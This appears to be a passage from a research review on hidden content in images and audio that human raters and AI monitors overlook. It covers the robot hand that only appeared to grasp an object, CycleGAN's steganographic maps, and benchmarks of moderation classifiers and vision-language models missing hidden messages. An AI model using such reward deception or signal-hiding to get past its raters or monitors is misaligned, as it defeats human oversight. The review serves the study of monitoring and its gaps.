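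OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. This works because a single camera records the direction of things but not their distance. A hand 80 centimetres from the camera covers as much of the picture as a hand 25% larger at 100 centimetres. A clip of a hand hovering in front of a ball can therefore look almost the same as one of a hand wrapped around it. Lang and colleagues would call this false appearance of success deceptive inflation.

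Christiano and colleagues had allowed for mistakes by raters, but for a different kind of mistake. Their reward model assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time:

P(rater chooses A) = 0.9 · P(A preferred to B) + 0.05

Random mistakes favour neither clip, so they average out over many comparisons. But raters who all watch through the same camera tend to make the same mistake, and collecting more of their comparisons only reinforces it in the reward model.

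DeepMind (2017) presented the method as a safety measure because a person who gives feedback throughout training can spot and correct undesired behaviour. They can do so only if the behaviour looks wrong in the clips. Here the raters were rewarding the behaviour, so more feedback of the same kind would not have corrected it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

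The source is first-hand and includes an animation of the hand, but OpenAI doesn't report how many raters the hand misled or for how long. The case also falls slightly outside the definition of view-dependent content, because the camera angle was part of the clip. A rater could not have exposed the gap by enlarging the video or sitting farther away. The raters needed information that the file didn't contain, such as the view from a second camera.

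### A signal in the maps

CycleGAN's hidden signal, by contrast, was in the file all along. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a pair of networks on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and the other, G, turned maps into photographs. Two further networks checked whether the results looked like real maps and real photographs. Training also penalised the pair for failing to recover the original after a round trip, by an amount

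‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph, y is a map, and the bars measure the difference between two images.

A photograph can't be recovered perfectly from what a map visibly shows, because the map leaves out details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. Yet the recovered photographs were almost identical to the originals. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back exactly, although the map showed plain grey there. The researchers found the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other sets of images.

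When Chu and colleagues zoomed in on areas of the map that had looked blank, they found faint variation, and raising the local contrast made it obvious. Real maps given the same treatment lacked this texture. Zooming in helps by lowering the pattern's spatial frequency to a range the eye sees better, just as a thumbnail reveals the word BREAD by raising its spatial frequency. On an ordinary desktop monitor 60 centimetres away, a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has about 20 cycles per degree, which is hard to see at low contrast. Enlarging it four times brings it to about 5 cycles per degree, where the eye is far more sensitive.

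The researchers then altered the maps to find where the information was. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 of the 256 brightness levels damaged the recovered photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Noise that varied gradually across the map did little damage. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. These results suggest that the signal was faint and fine-grained.

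They also edited a tree into two different places in a photograph of a grass field and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. So the texture encoded particular objects that G could recover.

This is the best documented of these cases because the researchers found the signal, measured it and explained how the training produced it. But the training didn't use human ratings. The signal arose because one network needed information that only the other could supply, and the networks that checked for realism didn't prevent it. A human rater would probably have approved the maps, but nobody tested this.

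Raters who judged JPEG previews of the maps might have missed the signal even when they zoomed in, just as listeners can miss sounds that a compressed audio preview leaves out.

### A poster on the London Underground

Some published designs also have accidental second readings, although well-documented examples are hard to find. In October 2026, passengers in London objected to a public safety poster with the line "Are they trying to hide something?" According to Creative Bloq's *Commuters appalled by accidental optical illusion ad*, the flat, featureless drawing was supposed to show a man looking over his shoulder, but some people saw a woman in a hijab. One wrote that it had taken "ages" to see the man.

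If the designers meant to show only the man, knowing this would have made it harder for them to see the other reading, which passengers noticed. But Transport for London, which runs the network, said that somebody had put the poster up without permission, while a social media user pointed to earlier official coverage of the same campaign. Creative Bloq calls the poster's origin unclear, so it is uncertain who approved the drawing or whether they overlooked the other reading. The two readings also don't seem to depend on size or distance, so the poster is more like the "Laurel" and "Yanny" recording than a hybrid image.

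### From cases to frequency

These cases prove that hidden content gets published and that training can produce it. They can't show how common it is, because the number of known cases depends on how many exist and on how likely each one is to be found:

cases found ≈ cases that exist × chance of finding each one

Forty known cases could mean that 50 exist and people have found 80% of them, or that 4,000 exist and people have found 1%. The chance of discovery also differs from case to case. Extremists who hide a symbol as a joke want their friends to find it, and they often post it where researchers are already looking, whereas nobody announces an accidental case. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent content that is deliberate or fairly easy to see.

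To estimate how often such images occur, someone would have to check a random sample in several views, whether or not anything looked odd. If a check of 3,000 images found nothing, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, by the usual rule that the upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size. That limit would apply only to the kinds of content the check could reveal. Neither Cauberghs nor the ADL drew such a sample, since they aimed to warn people about a practice rather than measure it.

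None of these cases shows a current image or audio model learning view-dependent content because raters missed it. A case that did would need a "yes" in all three columns below.

| Case | A model learned it in training | Human ratings rewarded it | Another view of the same file reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words and symbols, 2023–24 | No, users asked for it | No | Yes |
| Decoy Font | No, Lu designed it | No | Yes |
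| Robot hand | Yes | Yes | No |
| CycleGAN | Yes | No | Yes |

The closest case is the robot hand from 2017, but it was simulated. In audio, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice during testing, but the imitation was plainly audible in normal playback.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen. Chu and colleagues found the signal in the maps because the recovered photographs were too accurate to have come from the visible maps alone. An image generator doesn't normally reconstruct an original image from its output, so its developers wouldn't get this clue. They would have to examine the outputs under viewing conditions their raters never had.

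## Studies that showed the same hidden images to people and to models

Several research teams have made or collected images with known hidden content and measured how often people and models overlooked it. Off-the-shelf models did badly on the full-size images in every study. The findings differ on how much people miss and on whether shrinking the images solves the problem for models.

### What people missed when they knew the possible messages

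The largest count of human misses comes from *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose 62 hateful messages (23 slurs and slogans, and 39 pictures of symbols such as the swastika) and used an image generator to blend each one into 30 ordinary scenes. Three members of the team checked all 1,860 images. In the first round, they looked at the unaltered images at a controlled size and reported whether they could immediately see any message from the list. If they couldn't, they looked at blurred and shrunken copies in a second round.

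| Hidden content | Seen in the original | Seen only in the second round | Not seen | Missed at first, as a share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs and slogans | 248 | 356 | 86 | 59% |
| Symbols | 783 | 184 | 203 | 19% |
| Both | 1,031 | 540 | 289 | 34% |

People who knew the full list of messages, and knew that any image might contain one, still missed about a third of the messages in the original images. The 34% excludes the 289 images in which the annotators never found a complete message. Some of those images might contain a message that is legible in a view nobody tried.

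Other parts of the procedure probably raised the figure. The annotators had to see the message "immediately", so a longer look might have revealed more. Each label was the majority vote of three annotators, so one of them may have seen a message that the other two missed. The generator also blended the symbols in more strongly than the words, so the gap between 59% and 19% does not show that words are easier to hide.

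Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory VQA*, tested people on harmless images. For each dataset, three people labeled the hidden content in a tenth of the images, using a list that included "no illusion". They chose correctly for 97% of the images in the digit set, 93% in the animal set and 75% in the clothing set. The clothing score was lower partly because some labels are hard to tell apart, such as "shirt", "T-shirt", "pullover" and "coat". Even on plain pictures of the clothes, one Gemini model got only 67% right.

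When people had to type a hidden string of three to five characters instead of choosing from a list of possible answers, they got about 32% of the strings wrong. The list may therefore have helped them in the other tests, and an ordinary rater doesn't have one.

People did much better in two studies from 2026. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, collected 1,076 images from a working moderation pipeline and called the collection SquintBench. Most are profile photos with web addresses, contact details or slogans in their coarse structure, and nearly all mix Chinese characters with Latin letters. Six people transcribed every image and scored 98.6 on ANLS, a measure based on the number of single-character edits needed to correct a transcription:

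score for one string = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer string), or 0 if the edits reach half that length

A reader who writes BREED for BREAD needs one edit in five letters and scores 80. BROOM needs three and scores 0.

In the other study, *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images with Mixfont's Decoy Font. Ten people read 96.3% of the blurred grey messages without error when the images were 512 pixels wide, and 98.7% at 64 pixels. At the larger size, they also read nearly all of the outlined decoys.

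The purpose of the images explains much of this difference. Somebody who hides a web address from a monitor still wants people to read it, and Mixfont designed its font for human readers. People also supplied the reference answers for SquintBench, so text that all of them missed can't lower the human score. Qu and colleagues, by contrast, kept images whose messages appeared only after blurring or shrinking. Their result is therefore the better guide to content that people might overlook. SquintBench mainly shows which text models miss even though people can read it.

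### Some monitors also failed on plain messages

Qu and colleagues gave the 1,571 images with confirmed messages to six moderation classifiers. They also tested the classifiers on the 62 messages as plain pictures, with no scene around them. The table shows the share each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Plain slurs | Plain symbols | Hidden slurs | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Omni | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
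| Google's SafeSearch | 0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft's image service | 0% | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Q16, an open classifier | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |

Concealment explains only part of these failures. Even when the messages were not hidden, OpenAI's classifier flagged only one of the 23 slurs and one of the 39 symbols. Q16 flagged most of the unhidden messages but only 21 to 25% of the hidden ones. Even that figure overstates how well it detected hidden messages, because it also flagged 17% of images that hid only a digit.

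The researchers then tested nine vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They asked each model whether the image contained hateful, offensive or inappropriate content. The "direct" columns show results averaged over three versions of the question. The "step by step" columns show results from a longer prompt with instructions to blur the image, shrink it and sharpen its contrast before answering.

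| Model | Plain slurs | Plain symbols | Hidden slurs, direct | Hidden symbols, direct | Hidden slurs, step by step | Hidden symbols, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82.6% | 53.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
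| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1% | 59.0% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| LLaVA-Next | 8.7% | 43.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 73.9% | 82.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| CogVLM | 34.8% | 79.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CogVLM-2 | 39.1% | 17.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o scored perfectly on the plain messages because the researchers had used it to screen their list and dropped every candidate it didn't consider hateful. The two Gemini models didn't have this advantage and still flagged nearly nine in ten plain messages, so concealment explains almost all of their failure on the hidden ones.

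These models would also have added little to the human annotators' work, because they caught almost none of the messages that people missed on a first look. When asked directly, six of the nine models flagged none of the 540 images whose messages people saw only in the second round, and the other three each flagged less than 1%. Even on images where people saw the message at once, Gemini 2 flagged only 7.2% of the slurs and 5.4% of the symbols.

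The models are now old. But the newer ones in the 2026 studies have a similar weakness at full size.

### Telling a model where to look

Hints helped the radiologists looking for brain lesions much more than they helped these models. In Qu and colleagues' study, the step-by-step prompt lowered most scores. LLaVA-Next's score rose to about 10%, but in a separate check it flagged 9% of the images that hid only digits.

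A model might see a hateful message and decline to mention it. To test for this, the researchers asked the models to name what was hidden in 260 images. The hidden content was digits, which are unlikely to be offensive. Gemini 2 did best, naming the hidden content in 9.5% of the images.

Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, gave models a much stronger hint. Their benchmark, HC-Bench, has 112 generated images. Half hide text, in Latin letters or other scripts such as Chinese, and half hide an object such as a cat or a cathedral. They first asked eleven models a general question about what the image contained. No model found more than 1.8% of the texts or 5.4% of the objects.

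The researchers then told the models the answer, for instance by asking whether the image contained the word "POLO". The best scores rose to only 5.4% for text and 10.7% for objects. Instructions to zoom or adjust the contrast didn't help, and neither did worked examples. Every image contained the content named in the question, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. The models rejected true suggestions, whereas Vokey and Read's students often accepted suggestions that reversed speech contained content nobody had put there.

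Newer models sometimes report hidden text when told it is there, but still can't read it. İncidelen and colleagues explained to six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families how the two layers of Decoy Font work, and asked them to ignore the outlines and read the shading. No model read more than 1% of the shaded messages at full size. The two Gemini models now reported a second text in most images, but usually one unrelated to the real text. In signal detection terms, the hint lowered these two models' criterion without noticeably raising their sensitivity.

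This also casts doubt on some of the successes in ray__'s Hacker News thread, where GPT-5.6 gave the hidden message after a much vaguer hint. İncidelen and colleagues tested two other versions of GPT-5.6, which read 1.0% and 0.3% of the shaded messages when given the detailed hint. These low rates fit the suspicion that the model in the thread found the phrases online, though it may instead have used a tool to shrink the picture.

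### Fine texture over coarse letters

Human readers scored 98.6 on SquintBench. Four off-the-shelf models scored much lower, with Qwen3-VL-235B at 24.4, Claude Opus 5 at 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra at 8.3. The mix of scripts affects this ranking. On Latin letters alone, Claude and a smaller Qwen model both scored about 33, but on Chinese characters Claude scored 14 and the smaller Qwen model scored 24.

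The models also failed in different ways. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on 947 images, and on 561 of those it replied that it couldn't read the text or view the image. Claude and Gemini more often gave an empty answer, which amounts to reporting no text. An operator could send every "can't read this" reply to a person but would have no reason to recheck an empty answer, so GPT-6 Astra might be a more useful monitor than its score suggests.

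To find out why models miss the text, Peng and colleagues experimented on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that scored about 26. They considered three explanations. Fine texture might mask the coarse letters, as it does for people who look at a hybrid image up close. The letters might have too little contrast. Or the model might have too many visual tokens to attend to. These are the units into which it converts patches of an image, and there are typically about 400 for each of these images.

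| Change to the input | Visual tokens | ANLS |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 400 | 26.4 |
| Blurring | About 400 | 39.3 |
| Fewer tokens | 64 | 29.2 |
| Fewer tokens and stronger blurring | 64 | 67.0 |

Cutting the number of tokens raised the score by about 3 points. Blurring raised it by 13 points with the original number of tokens and by 38 points with only 64 tokens. Raising local contrast without removing texture lowered the score slightly, to 25.9. Texture is therefore the main obstacle. The number of tokens may also matter, but the experiment can't fully separate the two effects because reducing the tokens also changes the fine detail.

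Peng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, or *probes*, on the output of the model's vision component to test what information it contained. They used 500 pairs of synthetic images, with hidden text in only one image of each pair. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random image with the target above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes detected hidden text with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, but identified the characters with an AUC of at most 0.72 for Chinese and 0.61 for Latin letters.

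The model's vision component therefore detects hidden content much better than it identifies it. A monitor could perhaps use this signal to send an image to a person without identifying what is hidden in it. But the probes compared images from a single generator, so they might do worse on pictures that users upload.

### A smaller view and a trained model

A smaller copy should therefore help a model much as a thumbnail helps a person. Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B each original image with a copy at one eighth of its width and height. The model's score rose from 26.5 to 59.0, with no change to the model or the question.

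The copy contains no information that the original lacks, so the model had failed to use information it already had. But sending two images every time can hurt performance on other tasks. The same model's score on AI2D, a test of questions about diagrams, fell from 86.7 to 52.4 when a second view was added.

The researchers therefore trained the model to read hidden text from the original image alone. A fixed copy of the model, the teacher, received the original image, the small copy of that image and the correct transcription. The model being trained, the student, received only the original image and generated its own answer. At each token of that answer, training moved the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. This taught the student which characters were plausible as well as which one was correct.

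The trained model scored 88.6 on SquintBench when its teacher had both the small copy and the transcription. It scored 54.7 when the teacher had only the small copy and 41.8 when the teacher had only the transcription. Most of the improvement came from changes to the vision component. Training that component alone gave a score of 71.1, compared with 29.3 for the language component alone.

| Test | Before training | After training |
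|---|---|---|
| Hidden text (SquintBench) | 26.5 | 88.6 |
| Questions about diagrams (AI2D) | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| Questions about documents (DocVQA) | 95.9 | 93.0 |
| Text reading (OCRBench) | 879 | 833 |

These losses are modest. Conventional training on correct transcriptions reached only 72.5 on SquintBench and cut the DocVQA score to 64.7.

Other results suggest more caution. The trained model scored 88.6 on full-size images but only 49.6 when given just the one-eighth-size copies, so an operator who feeds it thumbnails would lose much of the benefit. On synthetic images with the faintest letters, it did no better than the untrained model. The method also failed on Ministral 3-3B, whose teacher often ignored the transcription it was given. That model scored 12.5, compared with 48.1 after conventional training. Every SquintBench image contains text, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often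 the trained model would report text that isn't there.

False alarms are a general problem with altered views. Qu and colleagues found that blurring an image and then raising its contrast increased the share of hateful images flagged from 3% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 21% to 82% for Q16. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) tested single filters of this kind with another model, on a mixture of the hateful images and images with hidden digits. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful images caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Guessing scores 50%, and no single filter scored much above 60%. Filters that exposed more hateful messages also made the model flag more harmless images.

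Chen and Soydaner's own detector makes seven versions of each image and compares them with the same seven versions of every message on a list. It learns which versions to rely on for each image. It caught 95.9% of the hateful images and passed 90.6% of those with hidden digits. But it can identify only messages on the list, and it did worse on unfamiliar families of symbols.

The remaining false alarms would matter a great deal where violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images hide a hateful message, and the detector wrongly flags ordinary pictures as often as it wrongly flags pictures that hide digits. It would catch nine or ten of the hateful images and raise about 940 false alarms. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, since most ordinary pictures hide nothing, but the study didn't measure this.

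### The conflict over shrinking

Li and colleagues reported that shrinking the HC-Bench images to between 32 and 128 pixels nearly solved the problem, with the eleven models recognising 91 to 100% of the hidden texts and objects. Peng and colleagues then shrank the 56 HC-Bench images with hidden text and found a much smaller gain, using Qwen3.5-9B and the four off-the-shelf models. The table compares these results with two others, for text only.

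| Study and images | Size of the shrunken copy | Models | Read at full size | Read when shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, HC-Bench | 32 to 128 pixels | 11 | 0–1.8% | 91–100% |
| Peng and colleagues, HC-Bench | One eighth of the original | 5 | 1.8–5.4% | 12.5–33.9% |
| Peng and colleagues, HC-Bench | 40 by 40 pixels | 5 | 1.8–5.4% | 8.9–25.0% |
| Chen and Soydaner, HC-Bench | 64 pixels on the longer side | 1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
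| İncidelen and colleagues, Decoy Font | 64 by 64 pixels | 6 | 0–1.0% | 93.7–100% |

Differences in scale explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The HC-Bench originals are 512 to 1,440 pixels on a side, so a one-eighth copy is 64 to 180 pixels, which largely overlaps the range Li and colleagues used. The 40-pixel copies are more likely to lose letters. If reading a letter takes about three cycles, as the research on noise and letters suggested, each letter must be at least six pixels wide. A 40-pixel row would then fit only six or seven letters, while "saccharine", a ten-letter word in HC-Bench, would need at least 60 pixels.

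The best size also varies between collections. On SquintBench, Qwen3.5-9B did much better with 40-pixel copies (68.6) than with one-eighth-size copies (38.2), but on HC-Bench it did worse with the 40-pixel copies. GPT-6 Astra gained nothing from either size on SquintBench. In about three quarters of its failures on the 40-pixel copies, it replied that it couldn't read or view the image, so some of the low scores may be due to the model declining to read tiny pictures.

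Differences in the models' abilities probably don't explain the conflict between the two main studies. Peng and colleagues used newer models, which should read shrunken text at least as well as the 2025 ones. Chen and Soydaner blame their results on the small size of their model, Qwen2-VL-2B, which found 17.0% of all the hidden content in HC-Bench at full size and only 2.7% after shrinking. That could be right, but Li and colleagues reported 96 to 100% for the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, which would be a surprisingly large gain from size alone.

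Scoring is a more promising explanation. Li and colleagues required an exact match for text but had people check the answers by hand. They also gave a model the answer as a hint if it failed the direct question, and their results for shrunken images don't separate answers given before the hint from those given after it. A model that couldn't read "POLO" but agreed that the image contained it might therefore have counted as a success. Scoring can't be the full explanation either, because Chen and Soydaner followed the same protocol and found almost no benefit from shrinking the images.

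Software that processes an image before the model receives it may matter too. Peng and colleagues point out that their preprocessing enlarged every small copy to about 256 by 256 pixels. Enlarging a copy doesn't restore the lost texture, but it means two studies can shrink an image to the same size and still give their models different inputs.

Li and colleagues wrote that people find such content instinctively, but they didn't measure this. Peng and colleagues asked two people to read the 56 hidden texts, with squinting allowed, and the two readers recovered 35.7% on average. That is a very small sample, and comparing its result with the models' 91 to 100% isn't quite fair, because squinting may reveal less than a properly shrunken copy. Still, the result casts doubt on whether people can clearly read all of the text, and it makes near-perfect scores from eleven different models harder to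 accept.

The 91 to 100% range is therefore best treated as an upper estimate. Shrinking clearly works for Decoy Font, whose letters are large, evenly spaced and cleanly separated from the outlines, but it works less reliably for text in generated scenes. When Qu and colleagues shrank images without other changes, the share of hateful images that GPT-4o flagged rose only from 3% to 18%, compared with 52% after blurring. To resolve the conflict, researchers would need to test the same models on the same shrunken files, without hints, and include images with nothing hidden in them.

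### Readers who knew to look

All the people in these studies had some reason to look for hidden content, or at least for text.

| Study | What people knew | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | The list of 62 possible messages | 66% of the confirmed messages, in the originals |
| Rostamkhani and colleagues | The list of possible labels | 75–97% correct, depending on the dataset |
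| İncidelen and colleagues | That an image might contain several texts | 96.3% of the shaded messages |
| Peng and colleagues, SquintBench | That they had to transcribe text | 98.6 ANLS |
| Peng and colleagues, HC-Bench | That they had to recover hidden text | 35.7% of the texts |

A rater who compares two market streets for beauty knows none of this. İncidelen and colleagues' participants were closest to this position, because their instructions asked them to write down whatever they could read and didn't mention hidden text. But the instructions did tell them to put each text on a separate line if there was more than one. Each person also saw 60 images at both sizes, so they would soon have learned that the images had two layers.

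None of these studies measures how often an uninformed rater misses hidden content. Qu and colleagues' 34% isn't a safe lower limit for that rate, even though their annotators were well informed, because an ordinary rater with plenty of time might find a message that an annotator didn't see immediately. A rater who hurries and expects nothing might miss far more.

A direct test would be simple but would need many people, because each rater can be surprised only once. If 100 raters each judged the same image with a hidden word during their normal work, then reported whether they had noticed the word, the estimated miss rate for that image would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

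SquintBench can't supply the missing figure because its images had already caused trouble for a reviewing model. This makes them realistic, but it also biases the sample toward images that models fail on. A model that scores 8 or 24 wouldn't necessarily miss most of the hidden text in the whole pipeline, and Peng and colleagues don't report how many images they searched to find the 1,076. The sample probably also overstates how well people do, since an image enters the collection only after somebody has noticed the text in it.

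## Experiments on what models see and hear differently from people

Before an AI monitor receives a file, software resizes the image or resamples the sound, and the model then converts the result into numbers. The monitor therefore has its own viewing conditions, and its input always differs somewhat from what a screen or headphones present to a person. This difference could explain some of the conflicting results on shrunken images.

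### Input limits

Most vision-language models have a *pixel budget*, a limit on the number of pixels they accept, and software shrinks larger images to fit it. For example, a 1,792-by-1,792 image has about 3.2 million pixels, so a budget of 0.2 million shrinks it to 448 by 448. Letters 20 pixels tall shrink to 5 pixels and become barely legible, but the five letters of BREAD are still about 90 pixels wide each. Shrinking therefore tends to remove fine hidden content, such as the texture in CycleGAN's maps, and keep coarse content.

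The number of visual tokens matters too. In the open model Qwen2.5-VL, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the 448-pixel picture becomes 256 tokens. A small object may fill only part of the area one token covers, with background in the rest.

The main limit for sound is the sampling rate. Many speech models, including OpenAI's Whisper, work with 16,000 samples per second, so they receive nothing above 8,000 Hz. A monitor built on one of them would miss the Mosquito tone, as most middle-aged reviewers would. If the software also averages the left and right channels, a voice with one channel inverted cancels out, as it does on a phone with one speaker.

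The *encoder*, the part of a model that produces the tokens, adds a further limit because it keeps some differences and discards others. In *HAFI-VLM*, Cui, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how three common image encoders divide their internal activity among coarse, medium and fine patterns. Each encoder had its own division, which hardly changed across six very different sets of images or after further training on questions about text in photographs.

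A standard encoder also receives only the image, so it produces the same tokens whatever the question is. A hint can change how the language component uses those tokens but not what they contain, which may be one reason hints helped models so little in the tests with hidden images. But Peng and colleagues got most of their improvement by retraining the vision component, so an encoder can learn to pass on hidden letters.

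### What a zoom adds

When people enlarge a picture, it fills more of their field of view. A model that receives an enlarged crop gets more tokens for that region, less background and sometimes pixels it didn't have before. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects.

Researchers gave three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, questions about small objects or text in photographs. The models first received the whole photograph, shrunk to fit a set size limit. If a model answered wrongly, the researchers added a crop of the relevant region from the original file, which corrected 2,753 answers. They then tried ways of showing the models the same regions again that took less compute, and repeated each one on a random region of the same size to account for answers corrected by chance.

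The table covers V\* and ZoomBench, the two question sets that are mostly about objects, with photographs that had lost at least half their pixels. Each range covers the three models.

| Second look | Failures corrected | Corrected with a random region |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the region's existing tokens | 4–9% | 1–4% |
| Keep only the region's existing tokens | 13–27% | 6–16% |
| Mask the background | 23–38% | 9–15% |
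| Add a crop without enlarging it | 20–27% | 2–4% |
| Enlarge the pixels the model had already received | 65–74% | 1–2% |

Enlarging the same pixels fixed about two thirds or more of the failures, even though it adds no information. In most of the failures, then, the model had received the detail, but in too few tokens to use it.

Several second looks could fix the same failure, so Ge and colleagues assigned each failure to the one that took the least computation among those that worked when the same look at a random region did not. If none worked, they concluded that the model needed new pixels from the original file. They repeated this at several pixel budgets. The next table shows the share of failures that needed new pixels, averaged over the models.

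| Questions | 17 times fewer pixels than the original | 4 times fewer |
|---|---|---|
| V\* | 23% | 12% |
| ZoomBench | 41% | 23% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 50% | 23% |

At the tighter budget, the existing tokens were enough to fix 4 to 19% of failures, depending on the model and the questions. Removing the background or enlarging the region fixed the other failures that needed no new pixels. Each time the reduction in pixels doubled, the odds that a failure needed new pixels were multiplied by 1.5 to 1.6.

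These shares probably overstate the need for new pixels, because the crops in the main experiment were often too small. When the researchers tried other sizes, 68 to 94% of the failures at the tighter budget needed no new pixels. Objects had to be 6 to 12 times larger per side than in the first image. Enlarging text stopped helping at about 4 times, and larger copies were harder for the models to read. Even with the whole photograph at full resolution, where a crop can't add pixels, zooming raised the two Qwen models' accuracy on V\* by 11 to 15 percentage points. Raising a monitor's pixel budget would therefore help but wouldn't be enough.

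A monitor would also have to work out where to look, which the researchers did for the models. When the models guessed where to look, their guesses covered the target in only 19 to 62% of questions at the tighter budget. Nothing in the study was hidden by fine detail, as BREAD is in the market street image. Enlarging that image would keep the fine detail, so a monitor would need enlarged crops to read small print and a shrunken copy to read coarse words.

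Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, reached a related conclusion with probes, the simple classifiers that Peng and colleagues also used. They estimated that in 84.4% of errors by one LLaVA model and 70.0% of errors by Qwen2.5-VL, the model encoded the necessary visual evidence but did not use it. This seems to conflict with the small gains Ge and colleagues got from repeating tokens. But both results may be right, because a probe trained to find one property can detect a signal that the language component never learned to use.

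*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that image encoders capture little about how objects are arranged. Letters formed by doorways and shadows depend on that arrangement, although the study didn't test hidden text.

### Images and sounds that a network treats as equal

Two inputs are *metamers* for a system if they differ physically but the system responds to both in the same way. A screen's mixture of red and green light looks the same yellow as light of a single wavelength, so the two are metamers for human colour vision. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues created metamers for neural networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

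The researchers gave a network a natural image or sound, x, and recorded its activity at one stage of processing, f(x). They then took random noise, x′, and adjusted it step by step to shrink the difference between f(x′) and f(x), relative to the size of the activity. They kept the result only if the network gave it the same label as the original and the activity for the two matched far more closely than it would for two unrelated natural inputs. Each stage receives only the output of earlier ones, so once the activity for two inputs matches at one stage, later stages can't recover the difference.

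For vision, the researchers used ten networks trained to classify photographs. Two groups of about 20 people sorted natural images and metamers into 16 categories. For hearing, they used two networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip, and 20 listeners chose from 793 words.

For both images and audio, metamers from early stages resembled the originals, and people recognised them. Recognition dropped steeply for later stages, and for images it fell close to chance (about 6% with 16 categories). Many late-stage metamers looked or sounded like noise to people, but the networks still recognised them as well as the originals. The same happened with networks trained without labels. Training a network on images designed to mislead it made its metamers easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

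So an encoder can discard differences that are obvious to a person. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary pictures, because most of these metamers don't look like ordinary pictures. The networks were also trained to name objects or words, and the encoders in current monitors may discard different information.

Networks mostly failed to recognise each other's late-stage metamers, and the metamers they did recognise tended to be ones that people could recognise too. Many of these blind spots are therefore specific to one network, so a second monitor with a different encoder might not share them.

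### Small changes that sway networks and people

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, calculated to make a network misclassify it. Researchers long assumed that such changes had no effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the eye's blur away from the centre of gaze, then calculated changes that made all ten misclassify the image. In the main comparison, no pixel's brightness changed by more than 32 of 256 levels, which is visible but doesn't normally make a cat look like a dog.

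Participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns of random noise, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". They made more errors on the altered images than on control images, where the same change was applied upside down and hardly affected networks. In another condition, pixels could change by up to 40 levels and neither label was right. For instance, an image of an aeroplane might carry a change that made networks answer "dog". People chose the label that the change favoured more than half the time, so the change steered their choices as well as making the image harder to recognise.

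With unlimited time, people generally named the altered images correctly, so *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used a more sensitive test. Its first experiment appears to reuse the 2018 data from 38 participants, so it isn't a separate confirmation. The next three experiments are new and had nearly 400 online participants each.

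In these experiments, people saw two versions of a photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels. In one experiment, the researchers altered one version towards one class and the other towards a second class, then asked about each class in turn. People's answers depended on which class they were asked about, so they weren't just choosing the sharper or less distorted picture. At 2 levels, people's choices matched the direction of the change 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to create the change.

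Choosing between two similar images is also what raters do. In the formula for reward models, a 52% preference corresponds to a difference in score of ln(0.52 / 0.48), or about 0.08. If training uses the penalty strength of 0.05 from the earlier example, it multiplies the odds of the preferred image by

e^(0.08 / 0.05) ≈ 5

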